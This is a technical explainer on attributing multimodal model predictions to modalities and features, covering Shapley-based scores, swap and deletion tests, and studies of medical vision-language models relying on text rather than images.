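# Explaining multimodal models: attributing a prediction to data types and to the features within them

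## Fused models and what attributing a prediction means

A fused model is a machine-learning model that combines two or more types of data to make one prediction. Each type of data, such as images, text, audio, sensor signals, gene expression or tables, is called a modality. Explaining a fused model means working out how much each modality contributed to a prediction, and which parts of that modality mattered. Much of this work comes from medicine, where a diagnosis is often based on a scan, notes and lab values. *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026) covers 155 publications on the subject from 2018 to 2025, 48% of which dealt with healthcare.

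*Cross-modal triage network* (Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta, 2026) describes a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and the referring physician's short note on why it was ordered, and sorts the patient into one of four urgency tiers. One network turns the X-ray into 64 vectors, one for each patch of an 8-by-8 grid, and another turns the note into a single vector. The model uses the note's vector to assign a weight to each patch. It then adds up the patch vectors using those weights and passes the result, alongside the note's vector, to the layers that make the prediction. The weights can be shown as colours over the X-ray to make a heatmap. A radiologist graded 116 of these heatmaps and found that 54.3% pointed to a clinically acceptable place.

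Suppose the model rates a patient as urgent and the heatmap is brightest over the right lung. Did the rating depend more on the X-ray or the note, and which features within them mattered?

The heatmap cannot show how much the image contributed to the prediction. These attention weights sum to one across the patches regardless of what the patches contribute, so the heatmap always has something to show, even if the last layers multiply everything from the image by nearly zero. The accuracy figures don't suggest that the image is decisive either. On the validation data, agreement with the reference labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.909 for the full model, 0.908 for a model trained on notes alone and 0.395 for a model trained on X-rays alone.

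A feature is the smallest piece of input that an explanation scores, such as an image patch, a word or a table column. An attribution is a number that measures how much a feature or a whole modality contributed to the model's output.

### Where the modalities meet

Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed inputs and feeds them to one network. Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into a vector, and combines the vectors inside the model. The triage classifier uses intermediate fusion. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines their predictions, for instance by averaging.

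Papers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently, so it is safer to go by a model's architecture than by its label. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, classifies joining independently extracted features as early fusion. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, join the learned vectors of a brain scan and a clinical table and call this late fusion.

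The point where the modalities meet determines how hard attribution is. If a late-fusion model adds an image score to a text score, those two scores are the attribution. Once the modalities mix inside the network, the effect of an image patch can depend on a word in the note, and there is no obvious way to divide that effect between image and text.

### Why a heatmap and a word list fall short

Researchers commonly explain each modality with its own tool. Brima and colleagues drew heatmaps for the brain scan and scored the clinical variables separately with SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP to give each feature an importance value for one prediction. The heatmap colours show normalised activation, so a warm region has high activation relative to the rest of the map. They don't show whether the scan as a whole had much influence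 on the diagnosis.

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop relying on such single-modality explanations for multimodal models. The main example is again a chest X-ray with a clinical text. The model outputs pneumonia, but a clinician sees no sign of pneumonia on the X-ray. A heatmap highlights the lungs, a separate word ranking picks out symptoms, and both look medically sensible. A model that combines lung opacities with the reported symptoms could produce these two explanations, but so could a model that ignores the X-ray and has learned that the word "cough" often accompanies a pneumonia label. A clinician who sees the explanations side by side may well conclude that the X-ray confirmed the diagnosis.

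This is an illustration, not an experiment, and it supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than Agarwal's. It is most convincing when each picture has its own scale, or when the picture shows attention weights. If one method scored patches and words in the same units of output, with both inputs in place, a total near zero for the image would reveal the shortcut. But the scores still wouldn't show whether a patch mattered only because of a word. This gap is widespread. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* and found that attention-based explanations were the most common kind and often failed to capture the full range of interactions between modalities.

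Agarwal also proposes a test that replaces modality m with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, and measures how far the output moves, Δf. The explanation for m must then move by at least α·Δf − β, where α is a positive constant and β is a tolerance. As written, the test guards only against understating a modality's role, though Agarwal presents it as a guard against overstating too. If the model doesn't use the image, Δf is zero and the bound is zero or negative, so an explanation that highlights the lungs passes. The pneumonia case needs an upper bound as well. Replacing one modality and measuring the change in output is a sound approach, and most methods in this field start from it.

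### Three questions that look alike

The question "How much did the X-ray matter?" can be about one fixed model, the information in the data, or the disease. People often cite evidence about one of these as if it applied to another.

Researchers can learn what a fixed model relies on by changing its inputs. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave a range of models a chest X-ray with clinical text and had them classify the case as normal or abnormal. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they swapped the X-ray instead, its accuracy was 82%. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced two-way task, so the answers were following the text. Models differ in how much they use the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer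 and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found one model that answered yes to every question regardless of the image, and four systems that used the image but kept about half of their correct answers after a swap to an X-ray with the opposite label.

Measuring what a modality adds is a different task, which requires training new models with and without that modality. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, did this for five chest findings. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.694 with two X-ray images, 0.749 with the physician's note, and 0.780 with the images and note together. Adding the images to the note therefore raised AUROC by 0.031, and adding the note to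 the images raised it by 0.086, though the confidence intervals for the note alone and for the combination overlap.

These differences show how useful the data are to a given kind of model, but not which data any one model uses. Suppose the X-ray and the note carry the same information and a fused model relies on the note. Swapping the note would make its predictions much worse, yet a new model trained without the note would learn to use the X-ray and do nearly as well. For the triage classifier, the full model and the notes-only model performed about equally well, so the X-ray added almost nothing to accuracy, but the full model may still have used the X-ray for a particular patient.

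Neither kind of experiment identifies what causes the outcome in the world. Shahid and Iqbal also trained a model on the radiologist's written findings, and it reached 0.979 because labelling software had extracted the labels from those findings. A correct attribution would attribute the prediction almost entirely to the text, but it would be medically useless. In the Alzheimer's model, a score from a standard cognitive test dominated the clinical variables, and Brima and colleagues warn that the test may rank so high because it is close to the diagnosis itself. The notes-only version of the triage classifier identified 14 chest conditions with an average AUROC of 0.995, which is much closer to Shahid and Iqbal's result for the radiologist's findings than to their 0.749 for physicians' notes. The datasets and encoders differ, but here too some label information may have reached the notes.

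Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed with two cases in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the purpose of an explanation should also decide how to calculate it. An applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what would change the output of the bank's model, so a feature the model never uses should score zero. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model, since many others would fit the data equally well, and prefers to spread the credit over genes that vary together. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, scores that spread the credit recovered more of the 40 than scores that didn't. But a gene that merely varies with a causal one also gets credit, so the ranking is a list of candidates for further testing.

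### Coalition values and the Shapley value

Most methods for the reliance question can be written in terms of the coalition value v(S), which is the model's output, or its accuracy, when the model receives the inputs in the set S and replacements for the rest. Replacements are necessary because most models cannot run with an input missing. They may be zeros, an average, a mask token, another patient's data or generated content, and the choice can change the scores.

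Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods differ in only three respects: how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results as a score for each input. Their framework also covers methods that train a separate model for every S. For those methods, v(S) describes the separately trained model rather than the original, so the scores measure the effect of retraining without an input.

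If v(S) is the output for one patient, the explanation applies to that patient. If v(S) is the average performance over a test set, the explanation applies to the dataset, and the two explanations can differ. For example, a model that relies on the X-ray for fractures and on the note for pneumonia may show an even split on average, even though it doesn't rely on the two equally for either kind of patient.

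Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. A black-box method only runs the model on altered inputs and records the outputs, while a white-box method uses the network's gradients, attention weights or intermediate activations. Black-box methods work on any model that accepts altered inputs, but the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features. Two modalities make four coalitions, but the triage classifier's 64 patches and up to 128 word pieces make up to 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57. With that many, a black-box method whose scores draw on every coalition has to sample or approximate. A method that removes one feature at a time needs only one run per feature, plus one on the full input.

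Once v is fixed, something has to turn its many values into one number per input. The most popular choice is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are modalities or features. Let them join one at a time, record how much v rises when player i arrives, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. Grouping the orders by who was there before i gives the formula:

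φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of players in S, and n is the total number of players. Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a player that never changes v gets zero.
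- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in those two.

Under the dummy axiom, the X-ray in Agarwal's shortcut model scores zero if replacing it never changes the output, however bright its heatmap is. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness holds only for a value function already chosen, and that the axioms do not determine that choice.

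### A worked example

Suppose a fused model reads one patient's X-ray and note and outputs the log-odds of pneumonia, that is, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Running it on all four coalitions gives:

| Inputs kept | v(S) in log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Image | 1 | 73% |
| Text | 2 | 88% |
| Both | 4 | 98% |

The simplest score for a modality is how much the output drops when that modality is removed from the full input. Removing the image lowers the output from 4 to 2, and removing the text lowers it from 4 to 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. They sum to 5, although the two modalities together raised the output by only 4.

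The surplus comes from double counting. Alone, the image adds 1 and the text adds 2, which makes 3. The remaining unit of the total is an interaction, meaning it appears only when both are present. Removing either modality also removes that unit, so both drops include it.

The Shapley value averages each modality's contribution over the two possible orders. If the image comes first, it adds 1 and the text then adds 3. If the text comes first, it adds 2 and the image then adds 2. The image's value is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and the text's is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, which sum to 4. Dividing each value by this total gives shares of 37.5% for the image and 62.5% for the text.

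These scores depend on the unit of output. In probabilities, the same four runs give drops of about 10 and 25 percentage points, which sum to 35, while the output rose by 48. The removal scores therefore sum to more than the total change in log-odds but less than the total change in probabilities. Shapley values sum to the total on either scale because they are defined that way. The image's value of 1.5 in log-odds is the 1 that it adds alone plus half of the 1 that needs both inputs. The even split comes from the symmetry axiom, and no run of the model showed the image contributing 1.5.

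## Measuring a modality by the accuracy lost without it

The removal score from the worked example can also be calculated by defining v(S) as accuracy on a test set. The score for modality m is then v(all) − v(all except m), the accuracy lost without it. This requires labelled data and at least one more pass over the test set per modality.

The two common ways to remove a modality are deletion and swapping. Deletion replaces it with an empty input, such as a black image or a row of mask tokens. The model may never have been trained on such an input, so part of the lost accuracy can come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Swapping replaces it with the same modality from another sample, so each input looks normal and only the combination is wrong.

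### Swapping: the Perceptual Score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, made swapping into a standard measure. For a model f and test samples with inputs x and correct answers y, the score of modality m is:

P(m) = (1/Z) × average over samples of [ 1{f(x) = y} − average over j of 1{f(x with m taken from sample j) = y} ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and j is a random test sample. To compare tasks, Gat and colleagues set the divisor Z to 1 minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. To compare models on one task, they set Z to the model's own accuracy.

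One test case was LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs. It answered 68.97% of questions correctly on the VQAv2 dataset. Accuracy fell to 36.46% with a random image and to 27.41% with a random question, so the raw scores are 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. The task version of Z, which uses the 31.42% accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, turns these scores into 47.4% and 60.6%.

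The score can also show that a model's high accuracy owes little to a modality. The method CSS led on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, so guessing them shouldn't help. On yes/no questions, CSS was right 83.11% of the time with the correct image and 82.52% with a random one. CSS adds training samples with masked objects or words and changed answers, and Gat and colleagues noticed that these samples had evened out the numbers of yes and no answers. They then trained an older model, LMH, on the CSS samples with the images and questions left unmasked. Its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, against 57.89% for CSS, so nearly all of the improvement came from the mix of answers.

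These scores don't sum to the accuracy that the inputs add. In one experiment, Gat and colleagues built data in which the label depended on the sign of a product of two factors, one in each modality. A neural network reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Swapping either modality lowered accuracy by about 50 points, so the scores sum to about 100 although the inputs had raised accuracy by only about 50. This is an extreme case of the double counting in the pneumonia example, because neither modality is useful alone. A logistic regression can't represent the product, so on the same data it stayed at chance and both modalities scored close to zero.

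Redundant modalities cause the opposite error. If the model can get the same information from either of two modalities, swapping either one doesn't lower accuracy, so both score zero. In a task where models answer questions about captioned images, swapping the caption did not change one model's results. Gat and colleagues took this to mean that the caption was redundant, but a model that ignored captions would have had the same score.

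Even the choice of performance measure can change which model appears to rely more on a modality. The caption experiment used two measures, one based on a single correct answer in the model's ranking and one that gives credit for several acceptable answers. Under the first, a model called FGA relied on the question more than a model called LS did, with scores of 51% and 30%. Under the second, LS relied on it more, with 63% to FGA's 45%.

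### Sharing the credit: SHAPE

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, replaced the single drop with a Shapley value over modalities. For two modalities the contribution score is:

S₁ = [ v(1,2) − v(2) + v(1) − v(none) ] / (2Z)

where Z is the model's accuracy with both inputs. A missing modality becomes zeros. For v(none), Hu and colleagues use the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, because an all-zero input produces one arbitrary answer that can change with the model's random starting weights. That is sensible, but it means that three of the four values come from the model and the fourth from the dataset.

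They also define a separate cooperation score:

C = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

In the pneumonia example this is 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1, which is the interaction. The published cooperation scores seem to be on the same scale as the contributions, that is, divided by accuracy. For the models that use early fusion, they look like this (all figures in %):

| Task | Accuracy | Contributions | Cooperation |
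|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 95.01 | Image 0.52, text 64.40 | 1.04 |
| Sentiment of video clips | 80.22 | Audio −0.01, text 11.46 | −0.02 |
| Relation between two sentences | 82.47 | First 21.34, second 38.25 | 42.52 |

Text contributes only 11.46% on the video clips because 71.04% of the clips have the same label, which leaves little accuracy to divide among the modalities. In the third task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither, and Hu and colleagues treat the two sentences as two modalities. The first sentence adds nothing alone, so its entire contribution is half the cooperation score. With late fusion, cooperation on this task dropped to 10.55% and accuracy to 69.77%, probably because the network could do little to compare the sentences before the final step.

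Hu and colleagues argue that the Perceptual Score goes wrong with three or more modalities because it measures each one only when all the others are present. They also say that it agrees with SHAPE when there are only two modalities, but their own results contradict this, since the first sentence had a Perceptual Score of 42.89% and a SHAPE contribution of 21.34%. The two scores should agree only when the modalities don't cooperate, and even then they may differ because the Perceptual Score swaps a modality's inputs between examples while SHAPE replaces them with zeros.

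Their other refinement is to split swaps by label. On the tweets, replacing the text with text from another tweet of the same sentiment did not reduce accuracy, while using text of a different sentiment eliminated nearly all of it. The model needed only the text's sentiment. For the sentence pairs, replacing the first sentence reduced accuracy by about 43% whether or not the new one came from a pair with the same label. The answer there depends on how the two sentences relate, and any replacement breaks that relation. An average over all swaps hides this difference between the tasks.

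Some researchers use these accuracy-based values to judge other explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats modality Shapley values, with test accuracy as v and zeros for missing modalities, as the ground truth for heatmaps. It adds up the positive heatmap values in each modality and checks how well the totals correlate with the Shapley values. But replacing missing modalities with something other than zeros could change the ground truth, even if the model stayed the same.

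### Retraining for every combination

Another option is to train a new model for each combination S of modalities and let v(S) be that model's performance. No model then receives unfamiliar kinds of input, because each is trained on the same modalities it gets at test time. The scores then measure how useful the modalities are, not how much one particular model relies on them.

*Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* (Soenksen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested the largest early example in medicine, a framework called HAIM, on 34,537 samples from 6,485 patients. The data came from 11 sources in four modalities: tables, time series, text and images. Existing networks turned the notes and X-rays into vectors, and XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, made predictions from the combined vectors. The 12 tasks were to predict ten chest diagnoses, discharge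 within 48 hours and death within 48 hours.

Eleven sources have 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 non-empty combinations, and Soenksen and colleagues trained a model on each one for both hospital tasks. For the chest diagnoses, they left out the radiology notes because the labels came from those notes. That left 1,023 combinations for each of ten diagnoses, bringing the total to 14,324 models. They then calculated Shapley values, using AUROC as v and 0.5 as the value for a model with no data.

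Images contributed most to the chest diagnoses, and time series to predicting discharge and death. Every modality had a positive value, though the gains shrank as more data was added. Models with several sources beat the average single-source model by 6–33%, but a comparison with the best single source would be more useful to someone choosing what data to collect.

The method for valuing whole modalities is also questionable, because its results depend partly on how Soenksen and colleagues divided the data. They set a modality's AUROC to the average over the models of its sources. All four image sources were summaries of the same patients' X-rays, so a weak summary would lower the value of images even if another summary were excellent.

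That division is even harder with HAIM's successor. *Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) describes a system that converts notes and images into text before making a prediction. A vision-language model receives each image with its accompanying report and writes a description of the image. Retraining without the image descriptions would therefore also remove some of what the radiologist wrote.

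### The dispute over LXMERT

In 2021, Gat and colleagues found that LXMERT relied more on text than on images. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) concluded that LXMERT and four similar models used vision more than text.

Their method removes one modality and measures how well the model fills in gaps in the other. They hid a phrase in a caption and measured the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse:

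L = −Σ log₂ P(hidden word | visible words, image)

They calculated L with the real image and again with every image region replaced by an average vector. The difference measures how much the image helps the model predict words. For the reverse test, they hid an object in the image and had the model predict its category, with either the full caption or only mask tokens. The loss for this test was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of an object detector.

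The test data were 1,000 photographs with five captions each. Removing the image made word prediction up to 25% worse. Removing the caption made object prediction only 1–10% worse, and LXMERT was the least affected of the five models.

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) deleted inputs from an LXMERT model that scored 72.5% on questions about images. (This is Anette Frank; the earlier paper is by Stella Frank.) The model's accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the text.

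| What LXMERT predicts | Removal | Effect of losing the image | Effect of losing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | Swap | Accuracy falls 32.5 points | Accuracy falls 41.6 points |
| Answer to a question | Deletion | Accuracy falls to 31% | Accuracy falls to 8% |
| Hidden words in a caption | Average vector | Loss rises | Not tested |
| Hidden object in an image | Mask tokens | Not tested | Loss rises about 1% |

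The results don't conflict if which modality matters more depends on the task. A model that answers questions can't do much without the question, because the image alone doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a number, a colour or a yes. Without the image, the model can still predict a number when the question starts with "How many". As Parcalabescu and Frank note, the deletion result reflects the task more than the model. Swapping in a random question lowers accuracy less than deleting the question, probably because the random question often has the same kind of answer and sometimes the same answer.

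Frank and colleagues instead tested whether each modality helps to reconstruct the other. They also used a different LXMERT, trained on image captions and never tuned to answer questions. They attribute the lopsided result to the training data. Its object categories came from an automatic detector whose top choice matched the human label only 38% of the time, even among objects whose label was on the detector's list. Captions give little help in predicting a detector's mistakes, so the models may have learned not to use the captions. When Frank and colleagues scored the same models against the human labels, the captions still made almost no difference. This is consistent with the models having learned to ignore captions during training, but Frank and colleagues did not retrain a model on clean labels to check.

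The 25% and 1–10% are also changes in two different losses, so they don't show that vision is, say, five times as important as language. They do support the claim that captions hardly affect object prediction.

Parcalabescu and Frank sided with the vision finding because their own measure, MM-SHAP, gave text a 41.9% share in LXMERT when the task was matching captions to images. But on question answering, the task Gat and colleagues used, the text share was 51.5%. The modality with the larger share therefore changed with the task, even though the method stayed the same.

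### Where accuracy misleads

Parcalabescu and Frank object to accuracy-based scores in general, and they give two reasons. They write the importance of vision as:

V = Acc(image, text) − Acc(no image, text)

Suppose the model mistakes a shadow on an X-ray for a tumour and gives the wrong diagnosis. Without the X-ray, it gives a different wrong diagnosis. Both accuracies are 0, so V is 0, although the image determined the answer. In the VQAv2 test, LXMERT got 31% of the questions wrong, and none of those cases could add to the image's score, however much the model's answers depended on the image.

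The other objection concerns models that predict whether an image and a caption match. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model predicts a mismatch. Deleting or swapping the image normally leaves that prediction unchanged, so V is 0 even if the model compared the original image with the caption.

For matching pairs the swap does change the answer, so the average over a test set need not be zero. But the result is still useless for comparing modalities. If a perfect model is tested on a set that is half matches and half mismatches, swapping the images turns the matches into mismatches, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. Swapping the captions has the same effect, so the two scores are equal regardless of how the model works internally.

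These are good objections if the question is what a model relies on, but they apply more to measuring accuracy than to removing a modality. Counting how often a swap changes the answer, right or wrong, would address the misread X-ray and keep the rest of the method. It would not help with the matching task, where swapping either input changes the same answers.

Accuracy is the right measure of what a data source is worth. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a scan gains nothing from a model that uses the scan and still gets the diagnosis wrong. Retraining, as in HAIM, suits this decision better than deletion, because a hospital that went without the scan would train a new model rather than feed blank images to its old one.

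### Text reliance in large models

Recent tests of large vision-language models on medical images mostly find heavy reliance on text. The most prominent example is *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Communications in June. The preprint of the same title (Buckley and co-authors, 2023) describes tests of GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama-3.2-90B and LLaVA-Med-v1.5 on 1,014 medical cases. The models' accuracy on the images rose steadily as they received more informative text, while people who interpreted the images did not improve with the text.

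A rise in accuracy shows only that the text was useful, and a doctor would want a model to use the patient's history. More worryingly, when Buckley and colleagues added mild suggestions of an incorrect diagnosis, accuracy fell sharply even on cases the model had been able to answer from the image alone, where the text overrode the model's reading of the image.

The models in the preprint are several generations old, but the problem persists. GPT-5 followed the text in the swap test by Restrepo and colleagues. In the audit of nine chest X-ray systems by Lotfinia and colleagues, a text-only model came within 5.7 percentage points of the best multimodal one. If a model can do that well on a benchmark without seeing the image, scores on that benchmark are weak evidence that any model uses the image.

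The small gap doesn't show that the multimodal systems ignored the image either, since they might have reached similar answers in a different way. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also covered the relevant part of the X-ray, covered an irrelevant part, and swapped in an X-ray from another patient with the same label. The same-label swap alone can't show whether a model uses the image, because a model that identifies the finding correctly and a model that ignores the image should both keep their answers. Covering the relevant part helps distinguish the two. Lotfinia and colleagues found that only the systems that used the image reached the level of radiologists.

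### Adding uncertainty to the scores

Gat and colleagues compute their error bars by repeating the random swaps. The error bars are about 0.4 points for LXMERT's image score, which shows that five swaps per question are enough. They don't measure how much a modality's importance varies from case to case.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, address this with a range for each new case. They train a separate model μ_S for each set of modalities S and define its value for a case with inputs x and outcome y as the reduction in loss:

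v(S) = loss(y, μ_none) − loss(y, μ_S(x))

The Shapley formula turns these values into a score for each modality. But the loss depends on the true outcome, which nobody knows yet for a new patient, so the score has to be predicted. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data in half, and use one half to train all the models.
2. Calculate each modality's Shapley value for every case in the other half, where the outcomes are known.
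3. Fit two curves that predict, from a patient's features, a low and a high percentile of those values.
4. Read off the two percentiles for the new patient. They are the ends of the interval.

If the interval for a brain scan runs from just below zero to well above it, the scan may improve predictions a lot for patients like this one, or it may make them slightly worse. Chandy and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the interval contains the true score. The bound is the chosen level, such as 90%, minus a correction that comes from smoothing the curves. The models stay fixed after the first step, so the interval doesn't show how much the score would change with different training data.

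The intervals can also help choose modalities for each case, by keeping those with the highest upper ends. Chandy and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into nine patches and treated each patch as a modality. The central patch had the highest average score, but the method chose a different patch for some images, which a single ranking for the whole dataset could not do.

They also used data from 557 people in an Alzheimer's study to predict a cognitive score from two proteins, amyloid-β and tau, and from cortical thickness on MRI. Tau and MRI were statistically significant for women, and no modality was significant for men. These subgroup results need care because they come from 36 tests across 12 subgroups, and many p-values were 0 or 1.00 to the precision given. The test also treats predictions from one fitted curve as independent observations, which can make a result look far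 more certain than data from 557 people justify.

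## Adding feature scores into a share for each modality

MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative to accuracy-based scores, needs only the model's output, not the correct answer. It gives every image patch and word a Shapley value, then adds up the values within each modality.

### How MM-SHAP works

The players in the Shapley calculation are now single features rather than whole modalities. Parcalabescu and Frank split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the image into a similar number of patches, 16 for most of their samples. A coalition can be any mixture of tokens and patches. Its value v(S) can be, for example, the probability that a caption matches a photograph. They black out masked patches and replace masked words with mask tokens.

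A photograph with a typical caption had about 40 features, which makes 2^40, or roughly a trillion, coalitions. Parcalabescu and Frank ran a random sample of 2p + 1 of them, where p is the number of features, so 81 in this case. Adding the features one by one in a random order and then again in the reverse order would take about as many runs. The estimates are rough for a single photograph. Parcalabescu and Frank sampled ten times as many coalitions for the individual examples they printed, and they expected the errors to average out over whole datasets.

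The last step turns the Shapley values φ into a share:

Φ(text) = sum of |φ| over all text tokens

Φ(image) = sum of |φ| over all image patches

Text share = Φ(text) / (Φ(text) + Φ(image))

Parcalabescu and Frank drop the signs because they want to count a feature as used whichever way it pushes the output.

The pneumonia example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the note consists of the words "cough" and "afebrile" (without fever), and the X-ray of a lung patch and a shoulder patch. On its own, "cough" adds 2.5 to the log-odds and the lung patch adds 1.5, while "afebrile" and the shoulder patch each subtract 0.5. "Cough" and the lung patch add 1 more when both are present. The image alone then gives 1, the text alone gives 2 and both give 4, as before. The table adds the features from top to bottom, and then from bottom to top:

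| Feature | Change, top to bottom | Change, bottom to top | Shapley value | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cough" | +2.5 | +3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lung patch | +2.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shoulder patch | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Afebrile" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Two orders give the exact values here because the only interaction is between two features, and each of them comes first once. Interactions among three or more features would usually require more orders.

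The absolute values sum to 3.5 for the text and 2.5 for the image, so the text share is 3.5/6, or 58.3%. With the signs kept, the sums would be 2.5 and 1.5, and the text share would be 62.5%, as in the earlier calculation. The absolute values add up to 6, but the output rose by only 4, so a share of 58.3% doesn't mean that the text produced 58.3% of the rise. A share also doesn't measure how much the features affect the output, so a model whose output barely changes when features are removed can have the same text share as one whose output changes from 2% to 98%.

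### Six models on four tasks

Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. These models date from 2019 to 2021, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Two of the tasks were question-answering datasets, VQA and GQA. In a third, the models judged whether a caption belonged to a photograph or had been chosen at random. The fourth was VALSE, a benchmark of captions with one wrong word or phrase, such as a number or action. A model passes an item if it gives the true caption a higher score than the altered one, so guessing would pass 50% of items.

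| Model | Average text share on VALSE | Accuracy on VALSE |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| ALBEF, tuned to locate objects from a description | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, tuned for image search on Flickr30k | 60.6% | 72.1% |
| ALBEF, tuned for image search on MSCOCO | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, tuned to answer questions | 62.4% | 50.7% |

Text share and accuracy did not correlate on this benchmark. The last two versions of ALBEF have nearly the same text share, yet one is the most accurate model in the table and the other's accuracy is close to chance.

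VALSE's counting tests show that a model's accuracy can fall while its text share barely changes. LXMERT scored 69.2% on an ordinary test with small numbers. In a harder version, the true captions had large numbers and the false ones small numbers, to catch models that prefer the small numbers common in training data. LXMERT's accuracy fell to 42.6%, but its text share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as a strength, since they want a measure that doesn't depend on success. But a developer who tracked only the text share would have missed the failure.

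The share is less stable when the relation between image and text changes. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% for MSCOCO photographs with their own captions and 62.8% with random captions. For the ALBEF version tuned on MSCOCO, the text share instead fell from 63.4% to 54.3%. A single figure for a model therefore depends on how many mismatched pairs the test set contains. The standard deviation between samples was about 12 percentage points.

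Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that unimodal collapse, a fused model's near-total reliance on one modality, can happen in either direction. Their figures support only the weaker claim that different models lean in different directions on the same task, since the averages ran from about 36% to 67% text, far from collapse. CLIP's even split was expected because CLIP keeps image and text apart until the end. The arithmetic may also contribute, since CLIP's score is a product of an image vector and a text vector, and each affects the score only through the other.

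The individual values hold some of the most useful information, including signs that are lost when their absolute values are added into a share for each modality. For a photograph of a thumb and a phone, one altered caption wrongly mentioned a keyboard. The word "keyboard" correctly lowered the matching score in ALBEF but raised it in CLIP and LXMERT.

### Models that write their answers

The six models above choose from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a generative model writes text one token at a time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured contributions in generative vision-language models and found that text outweighed images in every model and task they tested. Images contributed significantly more when the models wrote explanations than when they wrote answers, especially for chain-of-thought explanations, where the model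 writes its reasoning before it answers. A user who reads a detailed account of the image may therefore overestimate how much the image influenced the answer.

Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted MM-SHAP to models that listen to a recording and answer questions about it. They record the tokens of the model's answer to the unmasked input, then mask parts of the input and measure how the logit of each recorded token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) changes. For each input feature, they compute a Shapley value for every answer token and add up the absolute values. To mask audio, they silence short windows of the recording. They use as many windows as there are text tokens, so a 10-second clip with a 100-token question has windows of about 100 milliseconds.

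On multiple-choice questions about music, Qwen-Audio answered 44% correctly with an audio share of 0.23, and MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with an audio share of 0.50. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so MU-LLaMA was barely better than chance despite its perfectly balanced share. In MU-LLaMA, high feature scores were spread throughout the recordings, and negative contributions, which also count towards the audio share, were as strong as positive ones.

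Qwen-Audio's low audio share doesn't mean it ignored the audio. Morais and Fuentes examined 13 questions about a single sound, such as a bell, and found that the positive scores often fell on the moment the sound occurred. In the bell example, another high score fell on an unrelated piano note. These 13 hand-picked questions can show that the model is able to use the audio, but not how often it does.

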